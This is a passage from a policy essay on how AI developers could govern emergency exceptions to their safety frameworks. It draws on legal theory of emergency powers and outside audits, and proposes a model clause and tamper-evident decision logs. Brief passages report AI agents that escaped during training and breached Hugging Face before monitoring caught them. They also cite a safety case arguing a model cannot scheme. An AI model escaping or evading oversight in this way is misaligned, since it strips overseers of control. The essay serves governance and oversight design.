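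Ackerman doesn't want to copy this system, because it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just when the situation was worst. An AI company would have the same problem if it had to hand its model to a stranger during an attack. But it can separate the two decisions without replacing anyone. In Case B, where a developer wants to lend an unreviewed model to water companies under attack, one decision is whether the attack is serious enough to justify an exception, and the other is whether the model is safe enough to lend. The developer knows the most about the model but has no special knowledge of the water supply. A government cybersecurity agency could confirm the attack by telephone within minutes, without seeing the developer's secrets or knowing much about AI.

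Having an outsider confirm that an emergency is real would stop a developer from inventing one, but not from lending out a dangerous model during a real one. It is an easy first check, and it leaves the harder question of whether the model is safe to someone with the right skills.

### Approvals that become harder to renew

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman proposed a way for governments to act quickly after a terrorist attack without making their emergency powers permanent. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet, which he put at one week if it was already in session and two weeks at most otherwise. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%.

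Ackerman calls this rising threshold for extensions a "supermajoritarian escalator". A small minority can eventually end the emergency, so a leader who expects to need its votes has a reason to use the powers mildly from the start. The escalator also lets cautious politicians support the first extension and oppose the third without looking weak. South Africa has a simpler version, in which a bare majority can approve the first months but later extensions need 60%. Ackerman prefers rising thresholds to a fixed end date like Poland's, which applies even if the danger continues and so tempts officials to break the law.

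Ackerman's principle of a short unilateral period applies well to a company. A board can meet by telephone within a day, so by his reasoning a chief executive should have about a day to act alone. Requiring a larger majority for each extension would work less well. On a board of five, a majority and 60% both mean three votes, while 70% and 80% both mean four. More importantly, a legislature contains opponents who want to refuse, but a board whose members all want the company to succeed might approve the tenth extension as unanimously as the first. To make each extension harder to get, a company would have to bring in people with less and less stake in the exception, such as an outside reviewer for the first renewal and a public authority for the next.

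Ackerman also saw that a vote that is harder to win gives the executive more reason to hide embarrassing facts. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to all documents. When the emergency ended, an inquest led by the opposition would have to publish a report within a year. OpenAI's outside assessors are in a weaker position, since even Apollo Research can't speak freely with every employee.

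### Breaking the rule in the open

Another legal scholar, Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would rather have no emergency clause for extreme cases. He expects officials facing a catastrophe to do what they think necessary regardless of the law, and he fears that a law written to accommodate them will change permanently. He would therefore keep the rule strict and let officials break it, provided they admit it openly and accept the consequences.

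Gross's example is a prisoner who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping centre. He believes the police would torture the prisoner to find it, but he would keep the ban on torture absolute. Afterwards, the public would decide, usually through its elected representatives, whether to approve what the police had done. The officials might lose their jobs or go to prison, or the legislature might protect them from prosecution. Even then, the victim might receive compensation. Because officials can't know the verdict in advance, they have reason to break the rule only when they are convinced they must.

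Gross separates the question of what to do in a crisis from the question of whether any available action is free of serious wrong, which people often treat as the same question. The philosopher John Locke treated a ruler's illegal act as legitimate if it served the public good. Gross thinks this lets both the ruler and the public off too lightly, since nobody then has to take responsibility for judging the act.

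Under his model, the developer's framework in Case B would contain no emergency exception. The chief executive would lend the AI model to the water companies, announce that the company had broken its own rules, and wait for judgment. This would be more honest than relying on a clause that the company can interpret in its own favour, and the company could not cite one year's exception as permission for another the next year.

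But Gross assumes that officials will confess and that the public can impose a serious penalty, and both assumptions may fail for an AI company. A company may be able to keep a two-week loan secret, and a large developer might treat the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 as a business expense. Compensation has limits too, because no company could repay the victims of a major catastrophe. Some people harmed by a failed release would also live in other countries and have no vote on whether to forgive it.

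Ackerman objects that lawlessness may spread once officials treat it as a virtue. A frightened public might approve almost anything, and leaders might then keep it frightened. Competition creates a similar danger among AI companies. If one developer breaks its rules and the public thanks it, its rivals may claim emergencies to justify breaking theirs.

### Should outsiders defer to the people in charge?

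Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticise the view that courts should enforce constitutional rules as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. The opposing "accommodation" view is that the rules should relax in an emergency. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the argument in their later book *Terror in the Balance* that a president, on average, knows more about national security than judges or legislators and can act faster. On this argument, presidents make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect that outsiders who try to correct them will improve matters.

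Their point about knowledge applies at least as strongly to an AI developer, whose staff have spent months with a model that nobody else has seen. It is also a reason not to assume that review helps, because a reviewer who can't tell a safe release from a dangerous one only adds delay.

The argument for trusting the decision-maker is weaker when applied to a company. A president answers to voters and has a legal duty to protect the public, while a chief executive answers to a board and may profit from the release. A commentator in The American Conservative doubts that even presidents deserve such trust, arguing that they have invented and manipulated emergencies for petty or selfish reasons, and cites the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A company could likewise invent an emergency to meet a launch date.

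Courts may defer on some questions and not on others. The Dispatch argues that judges should decide for themselves whether the legal conditions for an emergency power exist. It discusses a law that President Trump could use only if there was an invasion, there was a rebellion, or regular forces could not execute the laws. A district court found that none of these conditions existed, but an appeals court deferred heavily to the president's own assessment. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies*, about the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, reconstructs a position between the two, in which judges treat officials' claims as important information but make the final decision on whether an emergency exists and whether it has ended. This position fits Case B well, because an outsider could give considerable weight to the developer's technical judgement while insisting on checking that the attack was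 real and ongoing.

### Conflicts of interest on both sides

A body that judges its own emergency exception has a conflict of interest, and outside review is one remedy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one kind of outside review, in which an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper cites research from other industries in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

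The reviewer may also have a conflict of interest. Auditors want to keep large clients, and a small firm may depend on one developer for much of its income. Homewood and colleagues answer that auditors also have reputations to protect, and recommend choosing a reviewer who sells the company no other services. Accenture would fail that condition because it is Anthropic's business partner. Concern for reputation is also a weaker safeguard in an emergency than in accounting, where a bankruptcy eventually exposes a careless auditor. If a reviewer carelessly approves ten risky loans of a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody may ever find out.

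Employees may keep quiet as well. Homewood and colleagues describe workers who fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements or benefit from a collective reward, such as a rising share price after a release. The company may fear that a review will show it ignored a known danger, which could help someone suing it for negligence. Private interviews and whistleblower protection reduce these problems, but they work better in a later investigation than during a one-hour call with the executives.

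### Time

*In Case of Emergency* (2009), an article by the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, responds to the usual objection to prior consent, which is that an emergency leaves no time for review. Emergency manuals are full of rules written beforehand, such as the instruction to airline passengers to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children. Passengers who follow this rule act faster than they would if they had to work out what to do, because someone has already thought the problem through.

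A developer can prepare in the same way. It can choose a reviewer, sign the confidentiality agreements and explain its models before an emergency. Homewood and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact person, early work with the lawyers and an internal review beforehand. These steps would all shorten an urgent review. In Case B, a reviewer who had read the model's Capabilities Report a month earlier would need to study only the loan.

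Preparation helps least with unexpected emergencies. At Three Mile Island, the rules forbade something the operators needed to do. A developer can list reviewers and questions in advance for any emergency, but it can't prepare the answers for one that nobody has imagined.

### Secrets and skill

Every additional person who learns about a model or its defences could leak the information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. The figure of 247 is hard to interpret without knowing how many outsiders had access, but model weights are valuable enough that even a small chance of theft matters.

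Banks and defence companies face similar risks and still admit reviewers. They limit each reviewer to the necessary files, record what the reviewer opens and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Homewood and colleagues add that reviewers may find security weaknesses before an attacker does. Some secrets also lose their value quickly. Ackerman points out that the location of a police raid is useful to terrorists only briefly. The name of the water company that receives the model in Case B may be sensitive tonight and harmless in a month, which is a reason to delay publication but not to exclude a reviewer.

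The shortage of skill is harder to solve. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm as possible reviewers:

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
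| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type of firm scores high on all three. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and METR, one of the organisations behind the paper, belongs to one of the rated categories, but the pattern is plausible. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, which would cost more and blur responsibility. That could work for an annual review, but for an urgent decision at night, a developer would do better to have one evaluator examine the model and a government agency confirm the emergency than to have two firms negotiate a joint opinion.

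### What a compliance review could find

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework makes the model safe enough. An emergency exception needs both. A developer might follow every step of its emergency clause and still give others access to a dangerous model. If the framework lets the chief executive decide alone, a compliance reviewer might find nothing to report.

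Vague wording causes a similar difficulty, because a reviewer can hardly prove that a developer who promised to act "urgently" was too slow. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies turn such promises into controls, which are specific steps a reviewer can check, and state the conditions that trigger each promise. Reviewers should say when a commitment is too vague to check.

The reviewer's sources matter just as much. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues propose, the reviewer reads organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. An exception that lasted one weekend might not appear in any of these. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also uses internal messages, interviews and system logs, where an engineer's late-night request for access would probably appear.

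Even in this version, a review takes place only once a year. A developer could make an exception in January and face questions about it in December, when memories had faded and the people involved had moved on. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by particular events, such as a major incident or a planned release. Any use of an emergency exception would be a sensible trigger. Such reviews would be rare if emergencies were rare, and a company that often used exceptions would pay for more reviews.

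A bad review result doesn't have to delay anything. Homewood and colleagues give companies three choices: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Their most ambitious proposal requires compliance only in the key areas. That seems reasonable, because a missing signature on a training record shouldn't hold up a release. But the reviews they propose are voluntary. The company defines the key areas and may reject a finding it disagrees with, so outsiders get information from the review but can't veto the company's decisions.

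By the time of the study, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. The evidence that reviews improve behaviour comes mostly from accounting and other older industries. It suggests that people take more care when someone will check their work, but it doesn't show how much a reviewer would catch at an AI company.

### When exceptions become routine

Gross criticises what he calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that a society can keep its emergency measures apart from its ordinary rules. This belief makes people more willing to accept extreme measures, because they expect to get rid of them later. Ackerman likewise fears that repeated votes of approval will weaken the sense that emergency powers are for extraordinary crises. NASA's six waivers before the Challenger accident show that exceptions can become routine even without an emergency.

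Outside review can slow this down because the reviewer remembers earlier cases and has no need to defend them. But it can also make matters worse, because a reviewer's approval can become a precedent. Ackerman gives the example of *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. By the 1980s hardly any constitutional scholar defended it, but the Court had still not formally overruled it when he wrote in 2004, and he feared that judges would use it again after another attack. Similarly, the developer in Case B could say next year that independent experts had already accepted a loan like this one, even if they had agreed only because a city was without water.

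A reviewer can limit the danger by approving one loan to one customer for a fixed time and recording what made the case unusual. Someone also needs to count the exceptions, because six in a year suggest that the ordinary review is too slow or that the company has stopped taking it seriously, even if each one was reasonable.

### How long should Case B wait?

A simple test helps to weigh the delay against what a prior review might prevent. The review is worth its delay when:

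p·q·H > c·t + (1 − p)·f·B

Here p is the chance that the release is a mistake, q is the chance that the review catches the mistake, and H is the harm the mistake would do. On the other side, c is the expected loss from each hour of delay, t is the number of hours, f is the chance that the review blocks a sound release, and B is the value of that release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release in ten is a mistake and the review catches half of the mistakes. A mistake does 1,000 points of harm, a sound release is worth 200 points, each hour of delay costs 2 points, and the review wrongly blocks 5% of sound releases:

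0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50

2t + (0.9 × 0.05 × 200) = 2t + 9

The two sides are equal when t is 20.5 hours. On these numbers, the developer in Case B should wait overnight for an outside opinion, but not three days for its own expedited review or two weeks for the ordinary review.

The answer depends heavily on H. The table also shows the expected value of releasing the model immediately, which is the benefit of a sound release minus the harm of a mistaken one, each multiplied by its probability.

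| Harm of a mistaken release (H) | Longest delay worth accepting | Value of immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 170 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 160 |
| 500 | 8 hours | 130 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 hours | 80 |
| 1,800 | 40.5 hours | 0 |
| 3,000 | 70.5 hours | −120 |
| 10,000 | 245.5 hours | −820 |

The test compares a review only with an immediate release, but the developer can also refuse to release the model, so the last row does not support a ten-day review. If a mistake would do 10,000 points of harm, even an instant review leaves an expected loss of 329 points, because half of the mistakes still get through, and refusing is the best choice. A developer considering whether to publish the weights of a very dangerous model is in this situation.

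If the developer can also refuse, a review of more than 40.5 hours is never the best choice on these numbers, whatever the value of H. When a review would take longer than that, the developer should release the model immediately if the possible harm is small enough and refuse if it is larger. The acceptable wait depends on the share of mistakes the review catches. If it caught 90%, the limit would rise to 76.5 hours, and a three-day review could be worthwhile for some values of H. If it caught only 10% and H was 1,000, the longest acceptable delay would be half an hour.

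The test also shows why it matters who supplies the numbers. Suppose an overconfident developer puts the chance of a mistake at 2% when it is really 10%. With the other figures unchanged, the longest acceptable delay falls from 20.5 hours to six minutes, and the developer would conclude in good faith that it had no time for a review. An outsider should therefore set the figures for harm and error beforehand, or at least question them.

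A developer can also reduce the harm of waiting. In Case B, it could let the model search a copy of the water company's software while the reviewer considered access to the live network. If this cut the harm of delay from 2 points an hour to 0.5, the break-even delay would rise to 82 hours, long enough for the three-day review.

For an emergency restriction, the same test usually favours acting first. Suppose that withdrawing the chat model in Case A would prevent 500 points of harm if justified and cause 100 points if mistaken. With the same error rates, a review would prevent 5 points of harm by stopping mistaken withdrawals but allow 22.5 points by blocking justified ones, so it would not be worthwhile even if it took no time. The result could change if a hospital had no substitute for the model and a mistaken withdrawal would lead to deaths.

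### Deterrence and other things the test leaves out

The most important omission is the effect of a review after the release. A developer that expects to be questioned about its decision may make it more carefully. If this reduced the chance of a mistake from 10% to 6%, the expected harm from an immediate release would fall from 100 points to 60, and the break-even wait for a prior review would fall from 20.5 hours to 10.3.

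A later reviewer can also limit the damage by ending access. If this reduced the harm of a mistake from 1,000 points to 400 as well, the break-even wait would be only 1.3 hours. Prompt and forceful review afterwards could therefore replace most of the benefit of prior consent for a loan that the developer can cut off, but not for published weights, because ending the exception would not bring them back.

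The test also leaves out some downsides of review. If a leak during the review would do 500 points of harm and had a 1% chance of happening, it would add 5 points to the expected harm of review and shorten the acceptable delay by two and a half hours. The test also ignores the effect of one exception on the next, and it lets benefits to customers offset harm to strangers. Nobody would have asked the people who live near the water company about that tradeoff, and they might not accept it.

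A later review will do little to deter a developer that thinks nobody will find out, or that expects at worst a fine smaller than the profit from the release. A rule that lets the developer act first and be reviewed afterward therefore needs automatic notice to the reviewer and a penalty large enough to affect the developer's decision. Without them, the rule is little different from letting the developer decide alone.

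## What should an emergency clause and its log contain?

An emergency clause should specify when a developer may act without its usual safety sign-off, who decides, how far the action may go and when it ends. The model clause below combines rules from computing, nuclear power and medicine with proposals from AI governance. No AI developer has adopted it. The time limits are starting points that a developer could adjust after practising with them.

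### A model clause

1. Trigger. The developer may act without the ordinary sign-off only if waiting for an expedited review would probably cost lives, cause serious injuries or shut down an essential service, and no action that its rules already permit would prevent this.
2. Invoker. Only the duty officer on the current rota may invoke the clause. Duty officers have no responsibility for sales or launches.
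3. Second person. A trained member of the approving body must agree.
4. Scope. The duty officer chooses the action that gives the fewest people the least access for the shortest time.
5. Expiry. The exception ends automatically after 72 hours. The outside reviewer may extend it once, by up to 72 hours. When it ends, the developer returns to a safe, approved state, and withdraws the model if there is none.
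6. Outsider. The duty officer notifies the outside reviewer within an hour of invoking the clause. If the action gives anyone a model, an ability or access that they didn't have before, the reviewer must agree first. If the reviewer and two named deputies all fail to answer for six hours, the developer may give access that it can cut off, for 24 hours.
7. Review. The outside reviewer starts examining the decision within five working days and publishes the findings within 60 days.
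8. Reversal. The outside reviewer or any member of the approving body may end the exception at any time, and the duty officer may not restart it.
9. Repeated use. A third use within twelve months also needs the board's agreement, and the reviewer must examine whether the ordinary rules need to change.

The duty officer can act alone, without invoking this clause, to pause, withdraw or limit a model with controls that the approving body has already cleared. The new filter in Case A is an untested change, so the developer would have to invoke the clause to install it. The reviewer doesn't have to agree first, because the filter gives nobody new access.

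### Which failure does each part prevent?

Without a defined trigger, a developer could call a launch date an emergency. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, includes a similar control. It lets named roles override access controls under conditions the organisation has defined beforehand, such as a threat to human life, and the system records each override. The emergency clause's trigger also excludes general urgency. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief window to use advanced AI before attackers catch up. OpenAI sells the models in question, but the argument is reasonable. A window of months still leaves time for a three-day review.

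Naming who can invoke the exception keeps the decision away from the people who most want to go ahead. Emergency procedures for computer systems show how this can fail. At VCU, a university in Virginia, an emergency board approves urgent changes beforehand and the full board evaluates them afterwards, but the person who requests a change and the person who approves it decide whether to involve the emergency board. At UCF (2017), a university in Florida, at least two members of the change board meet with the owner of the change to approve or reject it. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, which summarises the widely used ITIL 4 guidelines for IT services, says staff assess and authorise emergency changes faster, then document and fully review them. Most of these procedures therefore speed up review and add a second check afterwards. The emergency exception should be used more rarely than they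 are.

A second person who can refuse prevents one tired or self-interested officer from acting alone. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues based on Google's practice, points out that engineers may find it hard to reject a request from a manager standing over their desk. The second person should therefore not report to the duty officer.

They also need to understand the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for people who make such decisions, including finding an error planted in the safety case and predicting which of its claims would no longer hold after an update to a deployed model. A developer could require staff to pass both tests before they join the rota.

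NIST warns that requiring two approvals can be risky when public safety depends on an immediate response, which is a reason to let one person restrict a model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build highly capable AI, would let any staff member trigger an initial halt. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and engineers would have to present a safety case before training resumed.

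The limit on scope stops a local emergency from becoming a general release. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for hospital records, gives a doctor who overrides a patient's privacy settings the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. For AI models, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists ways to limit a deployed model by user, number of requests, ability and purpose, with shutdown as the most drastic option. The list comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes it for restricting models that turn out to be dangerous. A developer could use the same list when lending a model, by allowing one customer a limited number of requests for one purpose.

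Automatic expiry prevents an exception from continuing because nobody remembered to end it. NIST recommends that systems disable emergency accounts after a fixed period, rather than at an administrator's convenience. An AI developer also has to decide what happens when the exception expires. In Case A, removing the filter when its permission expired would bring back the danger, so the developer would have to withdraw the model instead.

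The one-hour limit for notice comes from the nuclear rule. The six-hour fallback keeps an unreachable reviewer from blocking a rescue, but it also gives a developer a reason to call when nobody is likely to answer. Naming two deputies in other time zones would help.

An outside reviewer's power to reverse a decision is worth little if the team using the model also controls the off switch. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's new controls, the company built its 35-second stop into the infrastructure that runs its models, so the stop doesn't depend on each research job having its own shutdown mechanism. The reviewer's order should go to staff who operate a control like this.

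The later review should be automatic, so that nobody has to decide whether an exception was important enough to examine. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends setting the criteria for a review before an incident, and lets anyone with a stake request one. Google's reviews also look for causes without blaming individuals. An officer who makes an honest mistake should have the same protection, as under the nuclear rule, because people who fear punishment are more likely to keep vague records.

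The limit on repeated use addresses a familiar problem with breakglass access, the engineering term for an emergency route around a system's normal permissions. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a strong culture of checking, its use can become routine and the reviews can become a formality. Some Google teams review the past week's uses at a meeting. If engineers keep needing emergency access for the same task, the team should usually build a safer ordinary way to do it.

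### The decision log

| Field | What the entry states | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When staff learned of the danger, invoked the clause and acted | Whether there was time for an expedited review |
| Invoker | The duty officer and the second person, with digital signatures | Who made the decision |
| Evidence | Test results, reports and an incident number | What they knew at the time |
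| Dissent | Who objected and why | Whether they ignored a good warning |
| Requirement set aside | The exact rule and the unfinished step | How often the developer has set aside the same rule |
| Alternatives rejected | Each permitted action and why it was inadequate | Whether the trigger was met |
| Safeguards kept | Filters, monitoring and limits still in force | Whether the action was narrow enough |
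| Expiry | The exact end time and what happens then | Whether anyone extended the exception without permission |
| Outcome | Benefits, harm and the time the exception ended | Whether the predictions were right |

The duty officer should complete every field except the outcome before acting. VCU doesn't expect staff to record emergency changes beforehand, which makes sense when a server has failed and every minute costs money. But someone who writes the entry afterwards already knows the result and may remember the evidence as stronger than it was. If ten minutes of writing would take too long, the officer could dictate the entry.

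Software can use the incident number to check part of the entry. Google uses such references, which Barrett and colleagues call structured justification, to confirm that a support worker who opened a customer's data was handling that customer's case. A developer could also make the log harder to skip by configuring its systems to refuse emergency access without an entry.

The log also needs enough detail about what happened next. In Case B, the developer should keep every command the model proposed and every command a person carried out, because a record that an engineer opened a session on a powerful system doesn't show what the engineer did there.

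### How an append-only log works

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry has a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

Here is a toy version in which each entry is a number:

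new fingerprint = remainder of (3 × previous fingerprint + entry) ÷ 97

Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 7 produce the fingerprints 12, 81 and 56. If someone later changes the first entry from 12 to 13, the fingerprints become 13, 84 and 65. Anyone who wrote down the final 56 can tell that the log has changed. Someone could easily cheat this formula by altering another entry to get back to 56. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

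The chain doesn't protect a log that only the developer holds, because the developer could change an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints after it. The developer must therefore send each new fingerprint to the outside reviewer immediately. This reveals no secrets, because the reviewer can't read the entry from its fingerprint. The reviewer could then detect if the developer replaced the entry, and could show that the entry existed by the time the fingerprint arrived.

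NIST recommends related protections for audit records, including signed fingerprints, storage on a physically separate system and write-once media. It also notes that people being audited may undermine the audit if they have privileged access to the records. The duty officer should be able to read and add to the log but not administer it.

None of this shows that an entry is true. If the officer writes that the hospitals had no substitute for the model, the chain will preserve that statement even if it is false. The chain also can't reveal an exception that nobody recorded, or a second log that the developer keeps secret. To find these, the reviewer has to compare the log with other evidence, such as a list of every model version that employees or customers used, bills for computing time and interviews with staff.

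### Case A, hour by hour

Suppose the hospitals in Case A reach the chat model through several software companies, so the developer can't separate their traffic from everyone else's that night.

| Time | Event | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 p.m. | A researcher reports the trick, and the duty officer reproduces it. | Time and evidence |
| 9:15 p.m. | The duty officer uses an approved control to limit requests from new accounts. | Restriction; no exception yet |
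| 11 p.m. | Engineers finish the filter. It blocks the trick in 20 of 20 trials and wrongly refuses 1 of 30 doctors' questions. | Test results |
| 11:15 p.m. | The duty officer invokes the clause and the second person agrees. The manager who works with the hospitals objects that 30 questions are too few. | Requirement set aside: five days of tests. Alternative rejected: withdrawal, because the hospitals have no substitute. Dissent: too little testing on medical questions |
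| 11:25 p.m. | The filter goes live. | Safeguards kept: all existing filters. Expiry: Monday, 11:25 p.m., then withdrawal |
| 11:40 p.m. | The outside reviewer receives notice and the latest fingerprint. | Reviewer's receipt |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | The reviewer lets the exception continue and asks for a daily count of refused medical questions. | Reviewer's decision |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | The tests need two more days, so the reviewer extends the exception by 72 hours. | New expiry: Thursday, 11:25 p.m. |
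| Thursday, 10 a.m. | The approving body examines the finished tests and gives the ordinary sign-off. | Outcome |

Twenty successful trials are weak evidence. If the filter missed 14% of attempts, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

But without the filter, the model has no protection against the trick. Even a filter that missed one attempt in seven would be a large improvement, provided it didn't create a worse gap elsewhere. The remaining tests check for such gaps, so the developer has to finish them even if nothing goes wrong over the weekend.

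### Case B, hour by hour

In Case B, the developer's rules already let it use the model inside a sealed research environment, so it can begin helping the water companies without an exception.

| Hours after the request | Event | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The defenders ask for the model. The duty officer starts the three-day expedited review. | Time and request |
| 0.5 | A government cybersecurity agency confirms the attack. | Evidence of the emergency |
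| 1 | The model begins searching a copy of the water software in the sealed environment. The outside reviewer receives the Capabilities Report. | Permitted alternative under way |
| 7 | The search fails because the flaw depends on settings in the live equipment. The duty officer invokes the clause, the second person agrees and the head of security objects. The request goes to the reviewer. | Requirement set aside: the unfinished Safeguards Report. Alternative rejected: the search of the copy. Dissent: risk of theft |
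| 15 | The reviewer agrees, with conditions. | Consent. Safeguards kept: the model stays on the developer's computers, six named engineers use it, and it can read data from one network but can't change anything. Expiry: hour 87 |
| 20 | The model finds the flaw. Human engineers write a repair and test it on the copy. | Commands and findings |
| 24 | The repair works, and the duty officer ends access. | Outcome |

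If the first search had found the flaw, the developer could have sent the defenders a description of it without giving them the model. After hour 24, it can send a description to the other water companies too, so one exception may protect all of them. If the reviewer had refused, the search of the copy and the expedited review would have continued.

The reviewer could answer within eight hours only if the request was clear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that a long document can leave out what a reviewer needs. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, or secretly work against its developers. They found it unclear which decision the argument was meant to support, and its main claim and description of the model's surroundings were not specific enough. In Case B, the developer should ask the reviewer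 to assess the precise claim that six named engineers can use the model on read-only data from one network for 72 hours without the model being stolen or changing anything.

A reviewer who already knew the model would be faster still. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain powerful models before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order doesn't make the government a night-time reviewer, but officials who had tested the model that month would be good candidates for the job.

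The potential benefit is realistic. R&D World reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators during a real attack in July, because they had to submit real attack commands to do their work. The investigators used a Chinese open model instead and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events within hours.

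Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and would benefit from looser rules. The episode also supports a narrower remedy than he might want. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its questions, and a developer could have provided one without an emergency exception by offering an approved model with fewer refusals to investigators it had already vetted. Because the investigators found a substitute, the log in Case B should also explain why no approved or openly available model would do.

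### Why may A act first while B has to wait?

The filter in Case A reduces what users can do with a model they already have, and every hour without it leaves a known danger in place. If the filter proves harmful, the developer can withdraw the model within minutes. In Case B, the loan gives people a new, dangerous ability before the safeguards are finished. The developer can cut off access, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo damage to a water network.

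Monitoring doesn't remove this difference, and the read-only condition protects the water company better than an alarm would. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to intervene, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the replay, and a model that could control pumps might do damage in less than 30 minutes.

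Case A would be decided the other way if certain facts were different. If the only quick repair were to replace the chat model with a newer, unreviewed one, the reviewer would have to agree first, because the new model would give users new abilities. If the developer could separate the hospitals' traffic, it should suspend service for everyone else and test the filter before reopening. It would then need no exception, because losing five days of revenue doesn't meet the trigger. If the filter refused many urgent questions about poisoning or drug doses, installing it might endanger more patients than withdrawing the model and warning the hospitals.

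The loan in Case B could go ahead and be reviewed later if the reviewer had approved a loan the month before that was identical except for the name of the water company. The developer could then ask for standing consent to such loans, with notice of each one. It could also act first if nobody answered for six hours while people were losing safe drinking water, but only by giving access that it could cut off. This fallback wouldn't apply if the defenders needed a copy of the weights because their network had no outside connection, however bad the attack was.

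### What would the clause cost?

The largest regular expense is having a reviewer available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Having reviewers on call at home would be cheaper, and several developers could share them. Developers that worry about rivals learning their secrets might object to sharing, although accounting firms already handle this problem by separating the teams that serve competing clients.

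Waiting can also cause harm, but not always to the developer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A company that can postpone its main product for six weeks can wait eight hours for a reviewer. In Case B, though, the water companies' customers bear most of the harm of waiting, so the developer's ability to wait doesn't settle whether the wait is justified.

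The clause could also make some emergencies worse. The second person might freeze, the reviewer might refuse a loan that would have worked, and staff might spend an hour arguing about whether the trigger applies. Yearly drills would reveal some of these problems. A useful drill would start without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long it takes to reach the second person, the reviewer and whoever can cut off access.

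### How could a developer evade it?

A developer could avoid the clause by calling a new model a minor update. Companies have honest reasons to review some updates lightly, because they now change their models often without retraining them from the beginning. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan for this, which is to rely on automated tests and supplement them with deeper reviews. The risk is that many small changes add up. If ten updates each made a model 2% better at finding software flaws, the total improvement would be about 22%:

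1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

The rule should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, not the previous week's version. It should also define an update by what changed, such as the weights, the tools the model can use or the people who have access, regardless of its marketing name.

A company can also avoid using the clause by changing the underlying rule. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the danger of AI persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. There is no sign that OpenAI did this to get a particular model released. But since then, no model has needed an exception from the framework for being highly persuasive.

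A developer could prevent this kind of evasion by delaying any change that weakens a requirement. Such a change would take effect 30 days after publication and would never apply to an emergency already under way, while a stricter rule could apply immediately. The outside reviewer should decide whether a change weakens a requirement, because a long rewrite can tighten many requirements while loosening the most important one. The delay would occasionally keep a bad rule in force for a month, but the developer could still use the emergency clause in a real emergency.

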